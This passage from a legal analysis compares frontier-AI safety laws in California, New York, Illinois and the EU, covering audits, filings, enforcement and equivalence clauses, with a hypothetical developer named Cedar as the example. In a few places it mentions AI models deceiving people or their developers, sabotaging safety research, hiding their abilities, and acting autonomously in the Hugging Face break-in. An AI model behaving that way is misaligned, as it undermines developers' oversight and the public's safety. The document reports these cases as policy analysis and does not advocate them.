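> If we cannot find a qualified evaluator in time, our own staff will run the tests on schedule. We will allow for the extra uncertainty when making decisions and complete the external evaluation as soon as we can.

With this addition, Cedar would have kept its promise in all three states if it allowed for the uncertainty. The wording also roughly follows the Code's exception, so Cedar does not need a separate version for the AI Office.

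If the evaluator was late with three models, a court could count one violation or three, whichever wording Cedar chooses. The Illinois text makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws, and nothing in it reduces a fine when another state has already imposed one.

Illinois's penalty for breaking a framework takes effect in 2027, but its duty to have one starts in 2028. If Cedar broke its California framework in mid-2027, the Illinois Attorney General might try to penalise it for failing to comply with "its own" framework. Cedar would have the better argument, since Illinois would not yet require it to follow one. The Illinois ban on misleading statements will already be in force in 2027, so the state could act that year if Cedar lied about its compliance.

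### What the Illinois auditor checks

The yearly audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large developer if that is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The statute does not provide for the state to license auditors or approve a developer's choice of auditor.

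Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The statute allows the developer to pay for the audit but does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether other paid work would disqualify a firm. Cedar should not hire the company that runs its six-monthly evaluations, because that company would be auditing its own work.

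The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants developed most of those standards for financial records, so the first auditors will have to work out what evidence is adequate to show, for example, that a company ran a pathogen test properly.

Law firms' summaries make the audit sound broader than it is. Latham & Watkins describe it as covering the requirements of the Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, also refer to the Act's obligations. Under the statute, the audit covers only section 10, which contains the rules on:

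- writing, publishing, following and updating the framework;
- transparency reports;
- summaries of risk from internal use;
- misleading statements;
- redactions.

The duties to report incidents, file a disclosure statement and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. But the framework must describe how the company responds to incidents, so the auditor would still check whether the company followed that description.

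The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out their responsibilities. A good auditor might find, for instance, that Cedar's head of safety can object to a release but cannot delay it.

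A company can pass the audit and still face a fine, because the auditor checks for substantial compliance while the penalty clause applies to any failure to comply with the framework. The amount of the fine depends on the severity of the failure.

#### Procedure, not safety

The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether the model is safe. Suppose Cedar's framework lets it release a model unless the model triples novices' success rate on a set of laboratory tasks for making a pathogen. Cedar runs the test, finds that the model makes novices 2.8 times as successful, and obtains the approvals its framework requires. That result might alarm many biologists, but the auditor could still find full compliance, because Illinois lets the developer set the threshold.

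This makes the audit more practical, since the auditor doesn't have to settle a scientific argument about how much risk is too much. But it also rewards modest promises, because a company that commits to testing its models "as appropriate" is less likely to fail than one that promises an external evaluation every six months.

#### What the public will see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the state a redacted copy and publish the same copy, with a high-level summary, on its website. The report lists the auditors, their methods, the kinds of information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

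The statute sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a developer that hires an auditor in January 2028 might not publish a report until late that year or 2029.

Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before audits become mandatory. This would give Cedar time to fix problems, but a written list of commitments it had broken could also become evidence in California, where the framework is already binding. Cedar should involve its lawyers before commissioning the audit.

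### When the auditor checks promises made for other laws

An auditor who checks whether Cedar followed its framework also has to check the promises Cedar included for the EU, at least where they concern catastrophic risk. For example, Illinois does not require the six-monthly external evaluation, but once Cedar promises it in the framework, the auditor has to check whether Cedar kept that promise.

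References to other documents can widen the audit much further. In its clause on model weights, Cedar promises to protect EU-covered models with the measures in Appendix 4 of the EU Code "or alternatives that achieve the same objectives". An Illinois auditor would have to examine Cedar's background checks, its isolated computing environments and its attempts to break into its own systems. If Cedar used an alternative, the auditor would also have to judge whether it achieved the same objective, which is normally a question for the AI Office.

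The AI Office would not have to accept the auditor's conclusion about Cedar's security, whether favorable or critical. But Cedar would find it awkward to defend a security measure to the AI Office after publishing an auditor's report that called that measure insufficient.

The audit is less likely to cover promises about manipulation. They usually fall outside the state definition of catastrophic risk, so an auditor could reasonably leave them out. If Cedar labels each commitment by region, the auditor can see what Cedar considers in scope, but still has to decide whether each label is legally correct. Cedar and the auditor should agree on the scope in writing before the audit starts, and the auditor should describe any excluded promises in the report. Otherwise, readers might assume a clean audit covers the whole document.

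### Registration, ownership and fees

A shared framework cannot replace the disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require from January 2027. California has no such registration.

Latham & Watkins' comparison shows that developers must renew the New York statement every two years and the Illinois one every year. Illinois also requires a new filing whenever a frontier model changes owners or the information changes materially. The Illinois statement must list every name the company uses, the addresses of its principal place of business and each Illinois office, and three contacts, one of whom is responsible for answering officials' questions.

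The Illinois rules on ownership are stricter for private companies. If Cedar is privately held, it must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the company or did so in the previous five years. It lists only owners of 50% or more if it is publicly traded. An investment fund that owns 8% of Cedar would be on the list while the company is private, but not after it goes public.

Large developers in Illinois also pay for the law's administration. The agency estimates its costs for the year, adds any deficit from earlier years and divides the total among the developers "pro rata". The statute does not specify whether the shares are equal or based on something like revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine lists fees and assessments among the core requirements that Illinois shares with the earlier state laws.

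After giving notice and holding a hearing, the Illinois agency can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the developer fails to file a statement or correct false information. A statement filed 40 days late could cost $40,000. The daily fine does not rule out other penalties, so the Attorney General might also seek up to $1 million for failing to transmit a required document.

Cedar can keep one internal record of its owners, offices and contacts for both states, but it still has to file two statements, pay any fees and track two renewal dates.

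### Enforcement so far

The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in effect, and there is no public record of a penalty under California's SB 53. The first prominent allegation of a violation came less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

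The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. For such models, the framework called for safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had found no such ability in this model, based on tests and the judgment of its own experts.

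OpenAI's defence has two weaknesses. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in a safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

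SB 53 does not settle whether an ambiguous promise means what the developer intended or what a reasonable reader would understand. Vague drafting would be a useful defence if courts accepted a developer's later explanation. If they did not, clarifying the promise in a safety report might count as a material change to the framework, which the developer would have to publish and justify within 30 days. A California judge and the AI Office could also interpret the same sentence in a shared document differently.

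#### California's lawsuit

California sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, and the suit does not appear to include a claim under SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each of the two defendants.

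The state had good reason to use older laws, since SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the break-in. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's report that the incident also fell outside the law's enforcement rules. The amendment OpenAI requested in August would extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation.

SB 53 might still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and California courts allow plaintiffs to prove one by showing that the defendant broke another statute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which resembles a claim that it broke its framework. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. The state can make that allegation about statements anywhere, including in a voluntary policy, so a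 company that moves its ambitious promises out of its compliance framework can still be liable for them.

The size of any fine depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly acknowledged, the fines for two defendants would total about $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it counted every customer who read a misleading statement, the total could be enormous. The court orders may matter more to OpenAI than the fine because they could change how it tests its models.

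OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other companies may face cases too. When the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena to OpenAI, it said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state laws (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

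#### Private lawsuits

Only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's penalties, but in November four private organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent their models from causing harm, and seeks a court order instead of damages.

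Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups concerned about future catastrophes. It is also unsettled whether they could use a developer's failure to follow its SB 53 framework as the "unlawful" practice. A developer would argue that this gives private groups a role the legislature reserved for the Attorney General. Plaintiffs could reply that the restriction applies only to SB 53's fines, not to a court order under a different law.

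#### The AI Office

The AI Office's only known actions since August have been requests for information, including requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins. These requests carry some legal risk, because the Commission can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If Cedar told the AI Office that it had completed every external evaluation on time, and its Illinois audit report later showed that one was seven weeks late, the false answer could cause Cedar more trouble with the AI Office than the delay.

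## When compliance with one law counts as compliance with another

Cedar can write one framework that meets several laws, but it still has to comply with each law separately. Deemed compliance, where one authority accepts compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own, would save more work. California, New York and Illinois all allow this for federal standards, but there appears to be no suitable federal standard yet. None of the three accepts compliance with another state's law or with the EU's.

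### How the state clauses work

Suppose a federal agency adopted a rule that required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to it within 48 hours. California's clause is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and New York's is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Under both, Cedar could follow the federal rule instead of the state's own reporting rules. The process has four steps:

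1. The state agency designates the federal rule. The rule's reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
2. Cedar declares to the agency that it will rely on the federal rule.
3. The state treats Cedar as meeting its reporting duties to the extent that Cedar complies with the federal rule.
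4. If Cedar breaks the federal rule, it also breaks state law.

The arrangement lasts until Cedar withdraws its declaration or the agency revokes the designation. The agency must revoke it if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions. Illinois uses the same basic steps but sets more conditions and may cover more duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates the federal standard | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency, after consulting the Attorney General |
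| How | May do so by regulation | May do so by regulation | Must do so on its website |
| What the federal standard must include | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, a substantially equivalent approach to catastrophic risk, and independent audits |
| State duties the developer can meet this way | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Probably every duty that the federal standard also covers |
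| Copies of federal incident reports | Not required | Required, at the same time | Not required |

A federal rule could qualify in one state but not in another. A 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would match California's but would be too slow for New York and Illinois, which allow 72 hours. A state could also reasonably refuse to call a rule equivalent if it covered only deaths and injuries, because it would leave out cases where a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone.

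In California and New York, Cedar would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports and submit its summaries of risk from internal use. So even a perfect federal standard would not replace the state framework in either place.

### Whether one federal standard must meet every Illinois condition

Law firms have described the Illinois clause in different ways. Wilson Sonsini reads it as requiring one standard to match the incident, risk and audit duties, and Morrison Foerster likewise wrote in July that any qualifying federal regime must also include audits. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, however, lists the framework, audit and incident-reporting duties separately, so a reader might conclude that Cedar could replace its Illinois audit with a federal one while still reporting incidents to the state.

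The Illinois statute supports the stricter reading. The agency designates federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that "meet all of the following conditions", and each condition refers to "the law, regulation, or guidance document" in the singular. A federal law that required rigorous audits but no incident reports would not qualify for any purpose, even replacing the audit.

It is less clear whether related documents can qualify together. If Congress passed a law requiring audits and an agency then issued incident-reporting rules under that law, Illinois might reasonably treat the two as one regime. Unrelated laws that different agencies enforce would be harder to combine.

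The audit condition is also slightly stricter than Illinois's own audit requirement. A qualifying federal standard must require audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting, but the Illinois audit doesn't cover the duty to report incidents. A federal law that copied the Illinois audit might therefore not qualify.

If a federal standard did qualify, the clause would treat a developer as complying with "this Act" to the extent that the developer met that standard. Read broadly, this could cover the whole Illinois law, including its whistleblower protections and disclosure statements. Morrison Foerster's July summary refers more narrowly to the law's "corresponding requirements". The narrower reading is more plausible, because the legislature probably did not intend to end whistleblowers' protection on the basis of a federal law that never mentions them. Cedar should keep performing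 any duty that the federal standard does not cover.

### What changes when a developer makes a declaration

Suppose New York designates the hypothetical federal 48-hour rule, and Cedar declares that it will rely on that rule. Cedar then reports an incident 60 hours after discovering it. The report would have met New York's own 72-hour deadline, but Cedar has broken the federal rule and therefore New York law. The Attorney General could seek a fine even if the federal agency took no action.

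McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* says the Illinois Attorney General could potentially enforce federal requirements that the federal government declines to enforce. The effect would be greatest for federal guidance, which is normally not binding. A developer that declared its reliance on a guidance document would be bound by it under state law.

The clauses may also bind a developer to more of the federal document than it wanted to use. California's clause makes any failure to meet the designated standard a violation, not just failures in incident reporting. If Cedar relied on the federal rule only for its incident reports, but the rule also required security tests, missing a test might violate California law. Whether Cedar could be fined is uncertain, because California's list of failures that can lead to a fine does not clearly include a missed federal test.

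A declaration could also put Cedar at odds with its own framework. If the published text promises to "report every critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days", and Cedar starts reporting only to a federal agency, it breaks that promise. The equivalence clause covers California's reporting duty, but it does not clearly excuse Cedar from following its framework. Cedar could avoid the problem by writing:

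> We report critical safety incidents as each state's law requires. Where a state has designated a federal standard and we have declared that we rely on it, we report under that standard instead.

The value of a declaration depends on whether the federal standard is binding. If it is, Cedar has to follow it anyway and might as well use it to comply with the state laws. If the standard is voluntary, Cedar would take on new legal duties to escape existing ones. A declaration would save little paperwork in New York, because the state still requires a copy of each federal report.

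### Federal candidates

No state appears to have designated a federal standard. In September, Morrison Foerster still described qualifying standards as something for the future.

#### The voluntary testing arrangement

The closest federal measure is President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to CSIS, the order set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the federal government access to their models before release.

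The arrangement fails the condition that all three states share because it concerns access for testing, not incident reporting. Its being voluntary does not by itself rule it out, since the state clauses accept guidance and cover documents that either impose or merely state standards for incident reporting.

It also falls short of the additional Illinois conditions. Latham & Watkins write that a federal framework could qualify in Illinois if the administration added audit, incident-reporting and risk-assessment requirements. The wording is stricter on audits than on incidents, because the federal document must "require" a large developer to undergo audits. Guidance that only recommended an audit would probably not be enough.

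According to CSIS, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced models. These agreements cannot qualify under the equivalence clauses because an agreement with one company is not a law, a regulation or a guidance document.

Such an agreement might still matter in California, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Suppose Cedar's contract with a federal agency prohibited it from publishing the result of a nuclear weapons test, while SB 53 required a summary of that result in the transparency report. Cedar could leave out the summary but would still have to publish the rest of the report. The Illinois law has no matching exception, although it allows redactions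 for national security.

#### Draft legislation

No state can designate the draft Great American AI Act or Anthropic's draft bill, because neither is a federal law until Congress passes it.

If Congress did pass one of them, each state would have to compare the final text with its own rules. A law that was meant to work in all three states would need to:

- require incident reports within about 72 hours, with a faster warning when someone is in imminent danger;
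- cover incidents similar to those in the state laws, including dangerous deception that has not yet hurt anyone;
- address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois law;
- require independent audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting.

The third condition could cause problems for a law with a short list of risks. A law limited to the four categories in Anthropic's June proposal, for example, would omit chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. California and New York might still accept such a law, because they consider only whether its purpose is to address catastrophic risk, but Illinois would have more reason to refuse.

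OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a stronger CAISI and a national framework that builds on the consensus in the three state laws. A federal law based only on what the three laws have in common would not qualify in Illinois, because Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits.

### The difference between equivalence and preemption

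Under an equivalence clause, the state duty remains in force and the state decides which federal standards satisfy it, whereas preemption removes the duty. If Congress passed a law that expressly overrode state rules on catastrophic AI risk, Cedar would no longer have to make declarations to the states, and state attorneys general could no longer enforce the overridden duties.

CSIS describes the White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations as aiming for a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. Developers would then have one set of rules, but if those rules proved weak, the states could not make up for it.

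Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. It contrasts SB 53 with the RAISE Act as the New York legislature first passed it, which prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. New York has since dropped that prohibition, so the contrast is now much weaker. But the argument about federal law still applies, because a federal law only as strict as SB 53 would prevent states from adding stricter duties if it preempted state law.

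Courts can also find that a federal law overrides state law even if the federal law doesn't expressly say so, for example because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Morrison Foerster suggests that the equivalence clauses make this finding less likely by reducing the conflict between the two sets of rules. A state could argue in court that Cedar was free to satisfy the state law by following the federal one.

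That argument depends on the state designating the federal law. If New York refused, Cedar would have to follow both laws, and the conflict would return. State enforcement could also create a conflict, since a federal agency that had deliberately chosen not to penalise a late report might object if Illinois fined the company for the same delay. An equivalence clause also cannot protect a state law that Congress expressly overrides.

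In July, Wilson Sonsini noted that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York law in court. The firm considered the Illinois law more vulnerable to a challenge because it requires a yearly audit.

### No recognition between the states or across the Atlantic

The three equivalence clauses mention only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents, so New York cannot use its clause to accept a California filing, and Illinois cannot use its clause to accept adherence to the EU Code. SB 53, SB 315 and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act also state that their duties apply in addition to those under other laws. If Cedar reports an incident to New York on the second day, it must still report the incident to California, even though the two laws define it in the same words.

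Cedar can reuse documents, however. All three states let a developer include its transparency report in a larger document, such as a system card (the technical report that many developers publish with a new model). Cedar could therefore put the information the states require in a public summary of its European model report, as long as it published the summary by the time of release and followed the Illinois rule on machine-readable text. This flexibility applies only to format, so the states would still judge the contents by their own standards.

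Some lawmakers have considered much wider recognition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for certain very large harms, such as a biological weapons attack that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. The protection would apply only if the developer published and followed a safety protocol, published a transparency report, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

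The Illinois General Assembly's text of that bill would let a developer with a similar protocol satisfy the publication conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or by entering into a suitable testing agreement with a federal agency. Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework would also count. The whole act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, which would achieve much the same result as preemption without litigation. SB 315 contains none of these provisions.

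The AI Act does not recognise compliance with American law either. Cedar cannot satisfy Article 55 by showing that California has received all its filings. It can use the same evidence in Europe, but the Commission will judge it against European law.

### Ways to show compliance in the EU

Article 55 lets developers show that they have met its duties by following an approved code of practice, complying with a harmonised standard, or using other adequate means.

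The EU Code lists detailed measures that a company can follow and the Commission can check, but following them is not conclusive proof of compliance.

The Code often leaves important decisions to the company. Cedar could define a risk tier, explain it at length and run every test on time, yet set the tier so high that few experts would consider the remaining risk acceptable. Article 55 requires companies to mitigate risk adequately, and the Commission could conclude that Cedar had not done so even though it followed the Code's steps. A company can also sign the Code and then fail to follow it. The experts who wrote the Code had no power to change the Act, so a court could find that one of their measures requires less than the Act does.

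A harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give a company more certainty. A company that complies with one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities assume it has met the legal duties the standard covers unless there is evidence that it has not. If a standard covered cybersecurity but not manipulation, Cedar would have to show in some other way that it had dealt with manipulation. Under the Act, companies can use codes of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard.

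A company that uses neither has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. An American framework could be most useful here. If Cedar had not signed the Code, it could submit its California framework as part of its evidence, along with the gap analysis that the Commission recommends. The analysis would probably show that the framework omits several things, such as manipulation and the reasons for considering each risk acceptable. Cedar would have to add these, but it could use the rest of the document unchanged.

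### Whether authorities should accept each other's rules

While California was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU Code or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency. It made the request in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter from its chief global affairs officer to Governor Newsom. The bill Newsom signed the following month accepted only designated federal standards, and only for incident reporting.

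The best argument for recognition is that it would reduce duplication. From 2027, Cedar will normally send summaries of its internal-use risks to three states every three months, or 12 filings a year about the same tests. If the states accepted one another's filings, Cedar would need only four. Its safety staff could spend the saved time improving the tests.

Lehane adds that national bodies can run tests that a state cannot, because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. This is a good reason for a state to use federal test results, but a weaker reason to excuse a developer from publishing a framework, since publishing one requires no classified information.

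The proposal was also seriously flawed because a developer would have qualified by signing the EU Code or an agreement, whereas the state clauses protect a developer only to the extent that it meets the federal standard. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to working with CAISI, so it could have qualified almost immediately.

Opponents can point to what each authority would lose:

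- If California accepted adherence to the EU Code, a developer might no longer have to publish its framework there, because the Code requires only a summary, and only in some circumstances.
- If New York accepted compliance with California's law, it might have to wait 15 days for an incident report instead of 72 hours.
- If Illinois accepted compliance with either state's law, it would lose its audit.

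A developer that could choose among these routes would have a reason to choose the easiest. Each state would also depend on another state's officials to interpret the rules and investigate violations. California officials might decide that a developer did not have to report a particular case of deception, even if Illinois officials would have disagreed.

Supporters can answer that authorities should compare the rules one duty at a time and recognise only those that are equivalent or stricter. That would prevent most of these losses, but European and state rules differ in so many places that authorities would have little left to recognise.

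Recognition would work better among the three states, at least for incident reports and internal-use summaries. California could accept reports that meet New York's rules without losing anything, because both states define an incident the same way and New York's deadline is shorter. If New York accepted reports that meet California's rules, it might receive them about 12 days later. It would be sensible to let developers file one report by the 72-hour deadline and send it to every state at the same time, as New York already plans to require for federal reports, so that each state still has the information it needs to act on its own.

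## How the laws have grown more alike

The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have borrowed freely from one another's bills, although none of the three states accepts compliance with another's law as compliance with its own. The borrowing is easiest to follow in four provisions: the size of the models a law covers, the harm it aims to prevent, the deadline for reporting incidents, and the duty to hire an outside auditor. All four appear in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed.

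### Four provisions in successive bills

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. New York rewrote its law in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July.

| Move | Model threshold | Harm threshold | Reporting deadline | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Mixed: no minimum training cost, but full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Mixed: more than 50 people instead of undefined "mass casualties", but $1 billion in damage instead of $500 million | Loosened: from 72 hours to 15 days | Loosened: from a yearly audit to a description of how the developer uses third parties |
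| RAISE Act of June 2025 to its amendment | Mixed: the same change, and no rule on distilled models | Tightened: from 100 people to more than 50 | Deadline unchanged at 72 hours, but fewer events count | No audit; an earlier draft required one |
| Amended RAISE Act to SB 315 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged at 72 hours | Tightened: yearly audit from 2028 |

The 10^26 FLOP threshold stayed the same, but the financial test that accompanied it changed. SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if the computing would also cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, and New York's first version had a similar test. Such a test covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper. If prices halved, a training run that once cost $150 million would cost $75 million and fall outside the law, though the model would be just as capable. SB 53 dropped the cost test and reserved its heavier duties for developers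 with more than $500 million in revenue.

The revenue test helps start-ups with rich investors. Suppose Birch, which has $40 million in revenue, spent $150 million of its investors' money on training its model. Under New York's June 2025 text, which Gluck compares with SB 53, Birch would have counted as a large developer and needed a written safety protocol. Under the amended text, it would have only the lighter duties.

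The casualty threshold fell as the laws spread. New York's first version required death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. According to CSIS, California's legislators lowered their threshold from 100 people to 50 in the final text of SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed. However, none of the later laws includes SB 1047's open-ended category of "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

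California is now the exception on reporting deadlines. SB 1047 allowed 72 hours, New York kept that figure when it rewrote its law, and Illinois adopted it. But the later laws require reports of fewer events. Under SB 1047, an incident only had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. Its list of incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and New York's June 2025 text used almost the same list. The Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 did not cover, might have met that earlier definition.

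Audit requirements disappeared and then came back. SB 1047 would have required an audit every year from 2026. CSIS reports that legislators added an audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. New York's initial bill also had one, which CSIS says opponents fought fiercely. CSIS says the signed New York text has no audit duty, but legislators had probably dropped it by June 2025, since Gluck's comparison does not list it among the duties in that month's version.

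Representative Daniel Didech proposed a yearly audit in February 2025 in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025). A year later, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced *SB3312* (2026) under SB 315's current title. The synopsis of SB3312 does not mention audits. Edly-Allen then added an audit to SB 315 through *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May.

Eight days later, she filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which softened the audit requirement by moving the first audits from 2027 to 2028 and having the auditor describe "material deviations" instead of every instance of noncompliance it found. But the amendment also strengthened the requirement by adding rules that the auditor be competent and have no financial ties to the developer. Illinois enacted these changes.

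Lawyers disagree about how similar the three laws have become. DLA Piper (2026) describes their scope and substance as very similar, with the audit as the prominent exception. Levi and colleagues see the Illinois law as an addition to an "emerging patchwork", whereas Davis Wright Tremaine see a de facto national standard. The laws' definitions support the idea of a national standard, but the separate filings, deadlines and audit give a compliance team some reason to see a patchwork.

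### New York's rewrite

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity".

The most important provision removed by the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, was the ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers also no longer have to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, although they must describe their internal governance.

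In other respects the new text requires more. The original did not require transparency reports, had no separate rules on internal use, and placed no duties on smaller frontier developers. It also limited a developer's responsibility for harm that someone else caused with its model, and the amendment dropped those limits. Hochul's complaint about specificity was reasonable, because California's ten topics tell a company much more clearly what to write, but she could have adopted them and kept the ban.

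MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York kept several important provisions from its own bill. The 72-hour deadline is the clearest example.

### Nine texts side by side

CSIS compared nine texts by the duties they set out, the companies and models they cover, and the risks and harms they address. Its analysis runs to June 2026. Six of the texts are state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that have not passed. The others are the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul Commitments and Anthropic's proposed transparency framework. CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal over other companies' policies because Anthropic had written it as a recommendation for legislation.

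All nine texts contain the same four duties: to write a framework, publish at least part of it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. Every text except Anthropic's proposal also includes security measures. The texts differ much more in scope, and CSIS summarises the pattern as convergence on how to govern a model but not on what to govern.

The finding is broadly right, but two features of the comparison make the agreement look stronger than it is. The comparison counts publication as a shared duty, even though the EU Code does not always require it. The nine texts were also not written independently. If Illinois copies a definition from California, the Illinois text adds little evidence that the definition is a good one.

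Several details in the CSIS report also conflict with the statutes:

- CSIS gives 15 days as the usual reporting deadline in Illinois, but the Illinois General Assembly's enacted text gives 72 hours.
- It has SB 53 applying from January 2027, a year late.
- It puts SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuned models at 10^25 FLOP. The bill set it at 3×10^25.
- It describes the casualty thresholds as numbers of deaths, although the laws also count serious injuries.
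- It defines FLOP as operations per second. The laws count the total number of operations in training, however long the training takes.
- It suggests that outside evaluators in Illinois could face penalties. In the version of SB 315 that the Illinois General Assembly's Senate passed, the penalty section applies only to large developers. SB 1047 would have penalised auditors.

CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with other states quickly moving towards California's text once it had settled on a less controversial version. This fits the laws' definitions well. But two of the three enacted laws have a much shorter reporting deadline than California's, so states did not adopt every part of its text.

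### Why the texts match

Legislators copied statutory language from several sources, not only SB 53. SB 315 takes its definition of catastrophic risk from California's current law, its disclosure statement from New York's, and its audit clause from SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required the auditor's report to assess the developer's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and the Illinois amendment of 11 May used the same words. The four parts of the auditor's report matched almost line for line in the two texts. The Illinois bill of February 2026 also proposed a public computing cluster called "ILCompute", after the "CalCompute" cluster in SB 1047.

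The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) states that the three laws appear to be an "intentionally coordinated set". CSIS also reports that important state lawmakers coordinated their efforts. Legislators are unlikely to have chosen identical numbers, such as 50 people and $500 million, independently. Copying explains these matches, but not why legislators preferred one text to another.

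The laws have grown more alike partly because the same people took part in several of the processes that shaped them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and, shortly after the veto, began chairing a working group for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI policy that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Many of the same campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, some with money from the same donors. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commented on nearly all the texts.

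CSIS prefers this explanation to the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules. CSIS traces the 10^26 threshold in most of the state bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which also served as a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. Shared experts can explain why similar ideas appear in Brussels and Sacramento, but they explain the differences less well. Bengio supported outside evaluation in both places, but only the EU Code kept it, with exceptions.

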